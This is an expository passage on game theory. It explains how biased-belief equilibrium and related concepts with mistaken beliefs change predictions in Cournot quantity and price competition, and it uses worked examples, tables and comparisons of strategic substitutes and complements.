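# Equilibrium with Mistaken Beliefs about Rivals, and What It Predicts under Strategic Substitutes

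## Nash equilibrium, correct beliefs and strategic substitutes

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's payoff depends on what the others choose. A player's best reply is the choice that gives the highest payoff given what the others choose, or given what the player believes they will choose. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution concept in game theory, every player's choice is a best reply to what the others actually choose. Economists use the concept to predict prices, quantities, bids and votes, and they often treat it as a single assumption about rational behaviour.

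Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose well given what they believe, and that what they believe about the others is true. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, describe these assumptions as rationality at the level of actions and rationality at the level of beliefs. A family of solution concepts keeps some version of the first assumption and drops or weakens the second. Their predictions depend heavily on whether a higher choice by one player makes the other want to choose higher or lower. A market with two firms is enough to show why.

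### What the belief assumption requires

Players need to know less to reach a Nash equilibrium than economists long supposed. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, begin with an observation that takes one line to prove. Suppose each player maximises their payoff given their beliefs, knows their own payoffs, and knows what the others are choosing. Then every choice is optimal against the others' actual choices, which is the definition of Nash equilibrium. Players don't need to know that the others are rational. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which two players get 2 each if both take the first option, 1 each if both take the second, and nothing if they mismatch. In one situation, both take the second option and each knows that the other is doing so. They are at an equilibrium even though the row player thinks there is an even chance that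 the column player is acting irrationally.

The conditions are stronger when players are unsure of each other's actions and assign probabilities to them. With two players, those probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's probabilities. With three or more, Aumann and Brandenburger also assume a common prior, meaning that beliefs differ only because information differs, and common knowledge of the beliefs, so that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. All of these conditions are sufficient but none is necessary, since players can always blunder into an equilibrium "by accident".

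When firms pick a definite quantity or price, Nash equilibrium requires that each firm's choice be a best reply to what it believes its rival will choose, and that this belief be correct. Correct beliefs are the more demanding requirement, because the definition doesn't explain how a firm comes to know a choice that its rival is making at the same moment.

### Two firms choosing quantities

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. If two firms produce quantities q1 and q2 at zero cost and the price is 1 − q1 − q2, firm 1 earns q1(1 − q1 − q2). Setting the derivative with respect to q1 to zero gives 1 − 2q1 − q2 = 0, so firm 1's best reply is (1 − q2)/2. Firm 2's is (1 − q1)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm produces 1/3.

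| Outcome | q1 | q2 | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Joint optimum | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Firm 1 leads | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The joint optimum is what the two firms would choose if they could sign a binding agreement to maximise their total profit. Without one, each firm has an incentive to deviate, because the best reply to 1/4 is 3/8, which earns 9/64 instead of the 8/64 from staying at 1/4.

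The last row is the Stackelberg outcome. Firm 1 commits first and foresees that firm 2 will answer with (1 − q1)/2, so it maximises q1(1 − q1)/2 and produces 1/2. Firm 2 then produces 1/4, and firm 1 would like to cut back to 3/8, its best reply. Firm 1 earns more than in the Nash equilibrium only because it cannot cut back. A mistaken belief can have the same effect. A firm convinced that its rival will produce nothing chooses 1/2 without any commitment, and a rival that anticipates this produces 1/4. Biased-belief equilibrium, in which players best-reply to distorted beliefs and neither would earn more with a different distortion, builds on that possibility.

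In this game, firms that reason about each other without limit each produce 1/3, even without the assumption of correct beliefs. Van Sloun (2025), in *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, describes rationalizability as relaxing that assumption. It requires only that each choice be a best reply to some belief that is consistent with the rival's rationality, with the rival's belief in the firm's own rationality, and so on. No belief justifies producing more than 1/2, the best reply to zero. A firm that understands this about its rival never produces less than 1/4. Its rival, understanding that, never produces more than 3/8, which raises the lower bound to 5/16. As this reasoning continues, both bounds converge to 1/3. So any concept that keeps best replies but predicts something other than 1/3 must let at least one firm hold a belief that unlimited reasoning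 would rule out.

This depends on there being two firms. With three, the chain stops at once because two rivals producing 1/2 each fill the market. Zero is then a best reply, and every quantity from 0 to 1/2 survives.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, start from weaker premises still. They replace assumptions about what players know of each other with two conditions on which actions count as plausible. All of a player's plausible actions must be best replies to the same belief, and plausible actions must stay plausible when the players discard the implausible ones. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, these conditions pick out exactly the actions used in the unique Nash equilibrium. Outside that class, a coordination game with payoffs like those above has three solutions that satisfy both conditions, and some games have none. Cournot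 competition is not zero-sum, so the case for correct beliefs there has to rest on something else.

### Substitutes, complements and the pricing case

In the quantity game, each firm wants to produce less when it expects the other to produce more. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer named this relation strategic substitutes, and the opposite one strategic complements. Their working paper *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), published as a journal article in 1985, distinguishes the two by whether more aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises the other's marginal profitability, meaning the extra profit from playing slightly more aggressively itself.

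Choices are strategic substitutes when the cross derivative of a player's payoff, taken first in the player's own choice and then in the rival's, is negative. For firm 1 the first derivative is 1 − 2q1 − q2, and differentiating again in q2 gives −1, so quantities are substitutes. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, write the slope of the best reply as minus the cross derivative divided by the second derivative in the player's own choice. Here the slope is −(−1)/(−2), or −1/2. The second derivative is negative where payoffs are concave, so the slope has the same sign as the cross derivative.

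Price competition between differentiated goods is the contrasting case. Heller and Winter use the textbook version, in which consumers are spread evenly along a street of length 1 with one firm at each end. Each consumer buys one unit from whichever firm is cheaper including travel costs, and production costs nothing. If travelling the whole street costs 1, firm 1 sells (1 + p2 − p1)/2 units at price p1. Its best reply is (p2 + 1)/2, with slope +1/2, as long as the rival's price stays below 3. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm charges 1 and earns 1/2.

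Commitment has a different effect in the price game than in the quantity game, where the leader gained at the follower's expense. A firm that sets its price first and foresees the reaction charges 3/2, and the follower charges 5/4. The leader earns 9/16 and the follower 25/32, so both earn more than at Nash, and the follower earns more than the leader.

*Multimarket Oligopoly* points out that both quantity and price competition can involve either strategic substitutes or strategic complements. Quantities can be complements, for example, when demand has constant elasticity. The linear examples follow the usual pattern, in which quantities are substitutes and prices are complements.

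A more common mistake is to confuse how a rival's choice affects my payoff with how it affects my incentives. A rival's higher choice can lower my profit without making me want to choose lower. Cooper and John keep the two effects apart by calling the effect on my payoff a spillover. Even specialists make this mistake. The introduction to van Sloun's paper describes strategic complements as games in which a player's utility rises when an opponent chooses higher, which is a positive spillover. The paper's formal analysis, however, uses the right condition.

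Relabelling the choices shows that the sign of the spillover is independent of whether the choices are substitutes. Heller and Winter describe Cournot firms by their unused capacity, 1 − q, instead of their output. A rival's higher output hurts a firm, but its higher unused capacity helps, so the spillover changes sign. The choices remain substitutes because both firms' scales are reversed, and the two reversals cancel in the cross derivative. The distinction matters for mistaken beliefs because wishful thinking, believing that the rival's choice is better for oneself than it is, is defined by the spillover. A wishful firm therefore underestimates its rival's output in the quantity game and overestimates its rival's price in the pricing game.

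### How far a belief error travels

Suppose each firm best-replies to a belief that is off by some fixed amount. Write β for the slope of the best reply, x1 and x2 for the two errors (belief minus truth), and d1 and d2 for the distance of each firm's choice from its Nash value. With linear best replies,

d1 = β(d2 + x1) and d2 = β(d1 + x2).

If both firms err alike, with x1 = x2 = x, the two distances are equal and

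d = βx/(1 − β).

In the pricing game, where β = 1/2, this comes to x, so if each firm overestimates the other's price by 0.1, both charge 1.1. In the quantity game, where β = −1/2, it comes to −x/3, so firms that overestimate each other's output by 0.1 each cut their own by only 0.033.

Feedback between the firms produces the difference. In both games, the error first changes each firm's choice by x/2. In the pricing game, each firm then sees that the other has raised its price, still adds its error to what it sees, and raises its own price by another x/4, then x/8, and so on, for a total of x. In the quantity game, each step reverses half of the previous one, so output falls by x/2, rises by x/4, falls by x/8, and so on, for a total change of −x/3. Cooper and John study the same mechanism for shocks to payoffs. They find that the total response equals the initial response times 1/(1 − β),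 a multiplier that exceeds 1 only under complements. The multiplier is 2 in the pricing game and 2/3 in the quantity game.

This assumes that each firm's belief stays a constant distance from its rival's actual choice. If each firm instead believed its rival would choose x above the Nash level, whatever the rival actually did, there would be no second round of adjustment. Choices would then move by the same amount in both games, rising by x/2 in the pricing game and falling by x/2 in the quantity game.

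Now let the firms err in opposite directions, firm 1 by x and firm 2 by −x. Firm 1's distance becomes

d1 = βx/(1 + β),

and firm 2's is the same with the sign changed. The ranking reverses: the factor is 1/3 in the pricing game and −1 in the quantity game.

| Errors | Quantities (β = −1/2) | Prices (β = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms err by x | each moves by −x/3 | each moves by x |
| Firm 1 errs by x, firm 2 by −x | −x and +x | +x/3 and −x/3 |
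| Only firm 1 errs, by x | −2x/3 and +x/3 | +2x/3 and +x/3 |

The last row relates to commitment because a mistaken belief can lead to the Stackelberg quantities. If a Cournot firm believes its rival produces nothing when the rival in fact produces 1/4, its error is −1/4. The firm then produces 1/2, which is 1/6 more than at Nash, and the rival produces 1/4, which is 1/12 less.

The middle row shows a problem for testing Nash equilibrium with market data. If firm 1 overestimates its rival's output by 0.1 and firm 2 underestimates by the same amount, firm 1 produces 0.233 and firm 2 produces 0.433. Total output is 2/3 and the price is 1/3, as at Nash, but firm 1 earns 0.078 and firm 2 earns 0.144, instead of 0.111 each. The mistaken beliefs therefore can't be detected from the average across firms.

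With arbitrary errors, both formulas apply. The average choice responds to the average error through β/(1 − β), and the gap between the firms responds to the gap between their errors through β/(1 + β). Across many pairs of firms whose errors are independent and centred on zero, an individual firm's typical distance from its Nash choice is the same in both games. But the two firms' deviations mostly go in the same direction under complements, so they show up in the average, whereas they mostly cancel under substitutes. An average close to Nash is therefore much weaker evidence for correct beliefs in a quantity game than in a pricing game, and it is better to look at the choices of single firms or the gap between them.

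Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find a similar split through a different mechanism. Their model has a large population of players who make no mistakes but see noisy public and private signals. Complementarity makes players rely more on the public signal, whose noise moves their actions together, while substitutability makes them rely more on the private one, whose noise moves their actions apart. These players choose how much weight to give each signal, whereas the errors above are taken as given.

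A result in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* (Neary, 2026) explains the reversal. In a two-player game, relabelling the choices of just one player turns substitutes into complements. If firm 2 is described by its unused capacity and firm 1 by its output, both best replies slope upward. Firm 1's error also changes sign, because overestimating firm 2's output means underestimating its unused capacity. Opposite errors therefore become common errors, and the quantity game has the same strategic structure as a pricing game. Neary proves that such a relabelling works on a network of players exactly when they divide into two groups with links only between the groups. Three firms in one market all affect one another, so no such relabelling exists for them, and the distinction between substitutes and complements is more than a matter of labels. Even with two firms, the algebra does not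 determine whether people tend to err alike or in opposite directions on the scale they actually think in.

### What is misperceived, and what keeps it in check

So far the errors have been assumed without explanation. A solution concept has to specify what players misjudge, and this varies between concepts. In biased-belief equilibrium, players misjudge the rival's strategy itself. In naive analytics equilibrium, introduced in *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020), firms misjudge how their own choices affect demand. In cursed equilibrium, players know how often rivals take each action but neglect how those actions depend on private information. In analogy-based expectation equilibrium, players expect a rival to behave in each situation as it does on average across a class of situations. Level-k players misjudge how far their rivals think ahead.

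A concept also needs a reason why the error neither grows without bound nor disappears. One possible check is to let a belief persist if those who hold it earn at least as much as they would with another. Heller and Winter use this check. He and Libgober (2025), in *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability*, apply it to ways of grouping situations together, and find that analogy-based reasoning can enter a population of players with correct models and persist alongside them.

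Agreement with data is a different test, and the two can conflict. The Cournot firm that believes its rival produces nothing earns 1/8, more than the Nash profit of 1/9, but the rival's sales would refute its belief. Heller and Winter observe that in two-player one-shot games, the outcome is Nash if players see what their rival did and hold beliefs consistent with it. To predict anything else in these games, a concept that requires beliefs to fit the data must therefore make the data noisy or the player's summary of them coarse.

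Spiegler and Waizmann (2026) do both in *Cross-Validation Equilibrium*, where players use a machine-learning tool to make predictions. In a Cournot example with varying demand, each firm's tool receives a noisy record of the rival's expected output at each level of demand. It then either predicts output separately for each level or pools the levels, whichever gives the smaller expected error on new data. Noisier records make quantities and prices more volatile. If there is no noise and the tool is allowed to predict each level separately, beliefs are correct and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

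The remaining check on beliefs comes from limits on reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, and a level-k player best-replies to a player of level k − 1, so the player stops after a few steps of the reasoning that led two Cournot firms to 1/3. The resulting belief doesn't have to yield good profits or fit past play well, which makes it suitable for games that people face for the first time.

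## How biased-belief equilibrium works

In biased-belief equilibrium (BBE), mistaken beliefs last when neither player would get a higher payoff with a different distortion. A false belief can raise its holder's payoff because it changes what the holder does, and the rival responds to that change.

### From distorted beliefs to choices

A biased-belief function, written ψ, maps the rival's real strategy to the strategy the player believes the rival is using. If a firm's rival produces q, the firm believes the rival produces ψ(q). The function covers every quantity the rival might choose, so it also describes how the firm's belief would change if the rival produced a different quantity. A firm with accurate beliefs has ψ(q) = q, and a firm that sees only half of its rival's output has ψ(q) = q/2. Heller and Winter call a belief blind if it stays the same whatever the rival does. A firm that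 is blind at 1/3 has ψ(q) = 1/3 for every q.

The biased game replaces the rival's real strategy in each player's payoff with the strategy that player perceives. In the running Cournot example, firm 1 acts as if its profit were q1(1 − q1 − ψ1(q2)), so its best reply is (1 − ψ1(q2))/2. In a Nash equilibrium of the biased game, each firm's quantity is a best reply to the quantity it perceives its rival choosing.

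Suppose firm 1 believes that firm 2 produces half of what it actually produces, while firm 2 has accurate beliefs. Then q1 = (1 − q2/2)/2 and q2 = (1 − q1)/2, which gives q1 = 3/7 and q2 = 2/7. Firm 1 believes that firm 2 produces 1/7, so it expects to earn 9/49, or about 0.184. It actually earns 6/49, about 0.122, which is still more than the Nash profit of 0.111. Firm 2, despite its accurate beliefs, earns 4/49, about 0.082.

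Two players who respond to each other may have no consistent pair of choices. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each promise to undercut the other's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. Heller and Winter avoid this by requiring ψ to be continuous, so that a small change in the rival's strategy produces a small change in the player's belief about it. Since strategies lie in a bounded range and payoffs are concave in a player's own strategy, every biased game then has at least one Nash equilibrium.

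### When no other belief would pay more

The firm that sees only half of its rival's output profits from its mistake, but it would profit more if it believed that its rival produced nothing. It would then earn 0.125, the Stackelberg leader's profit, instead of 0.122. The pair of beliefs in that example is therefore not an equilibrium.

To test a pair of belief functions, Heller and Winter give one player a different function and let both players settle into a Nash equilibrium of the new biased game. The other player keeps the same belief function but may end up with a different strategy. Heller and Winter judge the deviator by real payoffs, not the ones the deviator expects. Successful beliefs may spread by imitation, or an owner may hire a manager with useful misconceptions, so the theory doesn't require people to choose their own beliefs. In either case, the rival must be able to tell that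 it faces someone different.

The new biased game may have several equilibria, and the deviator may gain in some and lose in others, so the concept has three versions.

| Version | Beliefs must be | The deviator must fail to gain in |
|---|---|---|
| Weak BBE | continuous | at least one equilibrium of the new biased game |
| BBE | continuous and monotone | at least one plausible equilibrium of the new biased game |
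| Strong BBE | continuous and monotone | every equilibrium of the new biased game |

In all three versions, an equilibrium consists of two belief functions and two strategies. The strategies must form a Nash equilibrium of the biased game, and the test in the last column must hold for each player and every alternative belief function.

A belief is monotone if it never moves in the opposite direction to the truth. When the rival produces more, the firm may overstate the increase, understate it or miss it, but it can't believe that the rival has cut back. In games with finitely many actions, monotonicity means that if the rival plays one action more often and all the others proportionally less often, the player doesn't think any of the others has become more likely. Heller and Winter argue that this requirement is modest because people notice the direction of a change even if they misjudge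 its size.

The hawk–dove game illustrates what "plausible" means. Two players want the same resource, and each can share it (dove) or insist on taking all of it (hawk). Suppose two doves get 1 each, a hawk facing a dove gets 2 and leaves the dove 1/2, and two hawks get nothing. This is a game of strategic substitutes, since a player has more reason to play dove when the rival is more likely to play hawk. A player who thinks the rival plays dove with probability 1/3 expects 2/3 from either action and is indifferent.

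Now suppose both players are blind at 1/3 and both play dove. If one becomes certain that the rival will play dove, that player switches to hawk. The rival perceives no change and remains indifferent, so the new biased game has an equilibrium in which the rival also plays hawk and the deviator gets nothing. The rival can play hawk against any deviator, which is enough to make dove–dove a weak BBE outcome. But the rival has no reason to switch. Heller and Winter call an equilibrium of the new biased game implausible if the non-deviating player perceives the deviator as playing exactly as before, changes strategy anyway, and could have kept the old strategy in equilibrium. Once such equilibria are excluded, the rival keeps playing dove, the deviator gets 2 instead of 1, and dove–dove is ruled out. Other monotone beliefs don't change this result. To play dove against a dove, a player must put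 the chance of facing a dove at 1/3 or less, and monotonicity prevents that estimate from rising when the rival switches to hawk, so dove remains optimal for that player.

### Accurate and blind beliefs in Cournot competition

Heller and Winter first show that accurate beliefs can't sustain the Nash outcome in the Cournot game. Suppose both firms have accurate beliefs and each produces 1/3. If firm 1 becomes blind at 0, meaning it always believes firm 2 produces nothing, it produces 1/2 whatever firm 2 does. Firm 2 then cuts its output to 1/4, as a Stackelberg follower would, and firm 1's profit rises from 1/9 to 1/8. The new biased game has no other equilibrium, so the pair of accurate beliefs fails even as a weak BBE.

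The deviation doesn't have to be so extreme. If a firm produces 1/3 + h against a rival with accurate beliefs, the rival cuts its output by h/2 and the firm earns 1/9 + h/6 − h²/2. Any small increase in output raises the firm's profit, which peaks at h = 1/6, where the firm produces 1/2.

Two firms that are both blind at 1/3 can sustain the Nash outcome. Each produces 1/3, the best reply to its belief, and would continue to do so whatever the other did. A firm that produced 1/3 + h would earn 1/9 − h², because its rival would not cut output in response. No change of belief raises either firm's profit, so the outcome is a strong BBE.

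The next table gives the profits for all combinations of three beliefs, with firm 1's profit first. Profits are in units of 1/144, so the Nash profit of 1/9 appears as 16.

| | Firm 2 accurate | Firm 2 blind at 1/3 | Firm 2 blind at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 accurate | 16, 16 | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| Firm 1 blind at 1/3 | 16, 16 | 16, 16 | 8, 12 |
| Firm 1 blind at 0 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

In three cells, neither firm would gain by switching to another of these beliefs. Both firms are blind at 1/3 in one of them, and in the other two, one firm is blind at 0 and the other is accurate. All three remain equilibria when the firms can choose any continuous belief function. This is because the rival responds only to the quantity a firm actually produces, and blind beliefs can lead a firm to produce any quantity from 0 to 1/2, so a firm gains nothing more by deviating to a more complicated belief.

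In four of the nine cells, the firms produce the Nash quantities and each correctly believes that its rival produces 1/3, but only one of these cells is an equilibrium. The accurate firm and the firm that is blind at 1/3 have the same correct belief about the rival's actual output and differ only in what they would believe if the rival did something else. Heller and Winter think of the accurate player as someone who keeps looking for signs that the opponent is unusual and adapts to them, and of the blind player as someone who knows how opponents normally behave and ignores such signs. In this game, a rival can exploit an attentive firm. Heller and Winter conclude that rigid beliefs, which people often display, can be a feature of equilibrium rather than a sign that players have failed to reach one.

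### Results for other games

The argument for blind beliefs works for any Nash equilibrium of any two-player game in their framework. Suppose each player believes, whatever happens, that the other is playing their part of the equilibrium. Both beliefs are then correct, and each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. A player can't gain by adopting a different belief, because the rival perceives no change and keeps playing the same strategy, against which the original strategy was already optimal. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a BBE outcome. If it is strict, meaning that each strategy is the only best reply to the other, it is also a strong BBE outcome. Every game they study has a Nash equilibrium, so every one has a BBE. Because BBE allows all the Nash outcomes as well as others, data that fit Nash equilibrium can never count against it.

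In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, distorted beliefs don't change the equilibrium payoffs. A player who earned less than the Nash equilibrium payoff could adopt accurate beliefs and best-reply to whatever the rival actually did, which always secures at least that payoff. Since neither player earns less than the Nash payoff and any gain would come at the other's expense, both earn exactly that amount.

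The strategies in a BBE can still differ from those in a Nash equilibrium. In rock–paper–scissors, suppose player 2 believes that player 1 chooses each action a third of the time, no matter what player 1 actually does. Player 2 is then indifferent between the actions and can also choose each a third of the time. Player 1 has accurate beliefs and always plays rock. Both break even on average, and neither would gain from another belief, so this is a BBE. Heller and Winter describe it as a strong BBE, but it isn't one. If player 1 switches to paper, the new biased game has an equilibrium in which the indifferent player 2 always plays rock and always loses. That equilibrium is implausible, so it doesn't prevent the original outcome from being a BBE, but it does prevent it from being a strong one.

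If a player has a strictly dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the rival does, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. That player uses the dominant strategy under any belief, so the rival can't influence the player's choice by holding a biased belief. The rival can do no better than best-reply to the dominant strategy, and accurate beliefs ensure that it does. For example, both players defect in every weak BBE of the prisoner's dilemma.

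Distorted beliefs are most valuable when one player can influence what the other does, and this leads to an equilibrium that exists in every game, with one stubborn player and one accurate player. Among the strategies that are a best reply to some rival strategy, the stubborn player uses the best one to commit to, which is roughly the Stackelberg-leader strategy, and holds a blind belief that justifies it. Another belief wouldn't help this player, because no strategy available to them earns more against a rival who best-replies to it. The accurate player can't gain from a different belief either, because the stubborn player won't react to it, so the accurate player can do no better than best-reply to the stubborn player's actual strategy.

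In the Cournot game, this is the equilibrium with one firm blind at 0 and the other accurate. The blind firm earns twice as much as its accurate rival, even though it is permanently wrong about the market. In the pricing game, a firm blind at a rival price of 2 likewise becomes the price leader. It too earns more than at Nash, but its accurate rival earns even more.

Nothing in the theory determines which firm is stubborn. The Cournot game has one such equilibrium for each firm, besides the Nash outcome.

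### What happens without the restrictions

Even a weak BBE outcome must meet two conditions. Each player's strategy must be a best reply to some belief, since players always best-reply to what they perceive. Heller and Winter call such strategies undominated. Each player must also earn at least the lowest payoff that the rival can hold them to by using an undominated strategy. A player who earned less could do better by switching to accurate beliefs. In the Cournot game, the undominated quantities run from 0 to 1/2. A rival does the most harm by producing 1/2. The best reply to that is 1/4, which earns 1/16, so the minimum payoff is 1/16.

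If beliefs don't have to be monotone, almost every Cournot outcome that meets these two conditions is an equilibrium outcome. Take the joint optimum, where each firm produces 1/4 and earns 1/8. Suppose that when its rival produces q, each firm believes the rival produces ψ(q) = 1 − 2q if q is at most 1/2, and nothing if q is larger. The best reply to a perceived output of 1 − 2q is q, so the firm matches its rival's output up to 1/2. A rival that produces q therefore earns q(1 − 2q), which is greatest at q = 1/4. Neither firm can therefore gain by changing its belief, in any equilibrium of any new biased game. But these beliefs require that the more a firm's rival produces, the less the firm believes the rival is producing.

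Heller and Winter give a construction that works for any target outcome. Each firm's belief justifies its target quantity as long as the rival produces its own target. If the rival deviates by more than a small margin in either direction, the firm adopts a belief that justifies the harshest available punishment. In the Cournot game, it believes that the rival has shut down, so it produces 1/2. For deviations within the margin, the firm's belief shifts gradually from the first belief to the second, but quickly enough that the punishment outweighs the rival's gain from deviating. The proof covers games in which each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own strategy and weakly convex in the rival's, a class that includes Cournot competition, price competition and contributions to public goods.

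The resulting set of outcomes is very large. If both firms produce the same quantity q, each earns q(1 − 2q), which exceeds 1/16 for every q between about 0.073 and 0.427. The price could be anything from about 0.15 to about 0.85, so the theory predicts little about the market. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a well-known result that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome by threatening punishment. In BBE the players meet only once, and the threat comes from how a rival's beliefs would respond.

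Allowing implausible equilibria has a similar effect in finite games, even if beliefs remain monotone. As with dove–dove, each player has a blind belief that makes them indifferent between all their undominated actions. They are then willing to play their part of the target outcome, and equally willing to punish deviators whose behaviour they can't distinguish from anyone else's. Such a belief exists in every game with two actions per player but not in every larger game. Heller and Winter give a three-action game without one, in which an outcome that meets both conditions fails to be a weak BBE outcome with monotone beliefs. If beliefs may also jump, the folk theorem extends to all finite games, so continuity also rules out some outcomes.

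Their variant of the prisoner's dilemma shows how monotonicity and the plausibility requirement work together. Mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection pays 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 11 and leaves the cooperator nothing. The variant adds a third action, withdrawal, which gives both players nothing. Suppose each player recognises defection but mistakes cooperation for withdrawal. A player who expects the rival to withdraw expects zero from every action, so cooperating is a best reply. If the rival might defect, defecting is the only best reply. Both players therefore cooperate, and a player who tried to exploit the other would get at most 1.

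This belief isn't monotone, because a rival who moves from defection to cooperation appears more likely to withdraw. The only monotone belief that justifies cooperation is a blind one, that the rival will withdraw no matter what. A player with that belief sees no difference between defectors and cooperators, so either the player punishes defectors anyway, which the plausibility requirement excludes, or a defector gets 11. Cooperation is therefore possible if and only if monotonicity or plausibility is dropped.

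Economists had found similar results for commitments that don't work through beliefs. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) study players who hire agents to play for them under contracts that everyone can see. They show, using Cournot competition as an example, that any Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without harming the other, can become the unique equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues let players choose devices that respond to the rival's device, and find that equilibria can produce every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. In one example, each side of a divorce may hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. If both sides hire one, they cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

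An unrestricted belief function is much like such a device, since it fixes in advance how a player will respond to the rival, but each response must be a best reply to some belief about the rival. Distorted beliefs therefore can't produce cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, although flexible lawyers can. The same requirement limits punishment. A Cournot firm that could commit to any response could threaten to produce 1 and drive the price to zero, but no belief about its rival would make that a best reply.

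The predictive power of BBE comes from its restrictions on beliefs, and in the Cournot game it comes from monotonicity alone. Each belief about the rival's output has a single best reply in that game, so a firm that perceives no change never changes its quantity, and implausible equilibria can't arise. However, monotonicity also rules out the joint optimum and every other outcome in which both firms produce the same quantity below 1/3. At such an outcome, a firm could raise its profit by increasing its output to its best reply, because its rival would notice either an increase or no change and would therefore produce less or the same. Firms might still match each other's output because of a contract or a long relationship, but monotonicity doesn't allow this to be explained by beliefs that move in the opposite direction from the rival's actual output.

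## What biased beliefs predict when choices are strategic substitutes

Monotone beliefs exclude every Cournot outcome in which both firms produce the same quantity below 1/3, but they allow many outcomes above that quantity. Heller and Winter describe the allowed outcomes in Proposition 5, which covers all two-player games of strategic substitutes in which each player picks a number from a range.

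The result uses a scale on which a higher choice by one player, called a larger investment, helps the other. On this scale, a Cournot firm invests by leaving capacity unused. As in every weak BBE outcome, strategies must be undominated and each player must earn at least the minimum payoff. Strategic substitutes add a third condition, that neither player invests more than the best reply to the rival's actual choice. Conversely, an outcome that meets the first and third conditions and gives both players strictly more than the minimum is a BBE outcome, although the minimum required here is sometimes slightly higher if a belief has several best replies. If each player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own strategy, the outcome is also a strong BBE outcome.

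In terms of quantities, investing no more than the best reply means producing no less than it. In the running example, the small gap between the two directions of the result also disappears. A pair of quantities is a BBE outcome exactly when, for each firm i with rival j,

(1 − qj)/2 ≤ qi ≤ 1/2 and qi(1 − q1 − q2) ≥ 1/16.

### Why firms can produce too much but not too little

The argument that ruled out equal quantities below 1/3 applies to any firm that produces less than its best reply. Such a firm can move up to the best reply by adopting a blind belief in its rival's current output, and a rival with monotone beliefs won't respond by producing more.

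The same argument doesn't exclude overproduction. A firm that produces more than its best reply would gain by cutting back if its rival's output stayed the same. But a rival that notices the cut wants to expand, and this can lose the firm more than it gains. Heller and Winter use this response to build beliefs that support any outcome meeting the conditions. Each firm ignores increases in its rival's output above the target quantity, so the rival can't make it cut back by expanding, and it responds to cuts below the target by expanding too much.

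Simpler beliefs sometimes work too. Suppose both firms produce 0.4 and earn 0.08. The best reply to 0.4 is 0.3, and a firm that could cut back to 0.3 unnoticed would earn 0.09. Now suppose each firm always believes that its rival produces 0.2 less than it really does, or nothing if the rival's output is below 0.2. If the rival really produces q, where q is at least 0.2, the firm produces (1.2 − q)/2 and the rival earns q(0.8 − q)/2, which is greatest at q = 0.4. A rival that cut back to 0.3 would face an output of 0.45 and earn only 0.075. It would earn even less by cutting below 0.2, so neither firm can gain from holding any other belief.

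Under strategic complements, the construction is reversed, so players ignore a rival who invests more than the target and overreact to one who invests less. Each player is tempted to invest too little, and the threat is that the rival will respond by investing less too.

### The range of Cournot outcomes

Adding the two firms' best-reply conditions gives q1 + q2 ≥ 2/3, with equality only at the Nash equilibrium. Total output in a BBE is therefore never below the Nash level, and the price never exceeds 1/3. This rules out the joint optimum and also any unequal division of a cartel's output between the firms. Similarly, in a BBE of other games of substitutes, the two players can't both invest more than they do in every Nash equilibrium.

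The two firms' joint profit is Q(1 − Q), where Q is total output, and it falls as Q rises above 1/2. The Nash equilibrium therefore gives the firms the highest joint profit of any BBE outcome. In every other BBE outcome, at least one firm earns less than its Nash profit of 1/9. The other may earn more, and it earns most at the Stackelberg outcomes, which are two corners of the set. If one firm produces 1/2, the other can reach the minimum profit of 1/16 only by producing exactly 1/4.

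In a symmetric outcome where each firm underestimates its rival's output by x, each firm's output q satisfies q = (1 − (q − x))/2. Each firm therefore produces (1 + x)/3 and earns (1 + x)(1 − 2x)/9. The error x can't exceed about 0.28, because at that point profit has fallen to the minimum.

| Each firm's error x | Real output of each firm | Output each believes its rival produces | Profit each expects | Profit each earns |
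|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| 0.28 | 0.427 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.063 |

The gap between the last two columns is a reason for caution. At the largest error, each firm expects nearly three times the profit it earns, and a market price of 0.427 when the actual price is 0.146. Firms that see prices and their own accounts would need an explanation for these differences, but BBE doesn't require them to have one.

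### Why both firms think wishfully

Wishful thinking follows from the same condition. A firm's output is the best reply to the rival output it perceives, and in a BBE it is at least as large as the best reply to the rival's real output. Since the best reply falls as the rival's output rises, the perceived output can't exceed the real one. Heller and Winter prove the general version for any player whose strategy isn't at the end of its range. The result includes accurate beliefs as a limiting case, so strictly it shows that no such player is pessimistic.

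One firm can profit by underestimating an attentive rival, but when both firms do it, they flood the market. Let firm 1 underestimate by x1 and firm 2 by x2. Then

q1 = (1 + 2x1 − x2)/3 and price = (1 − x1 − x2)/3,

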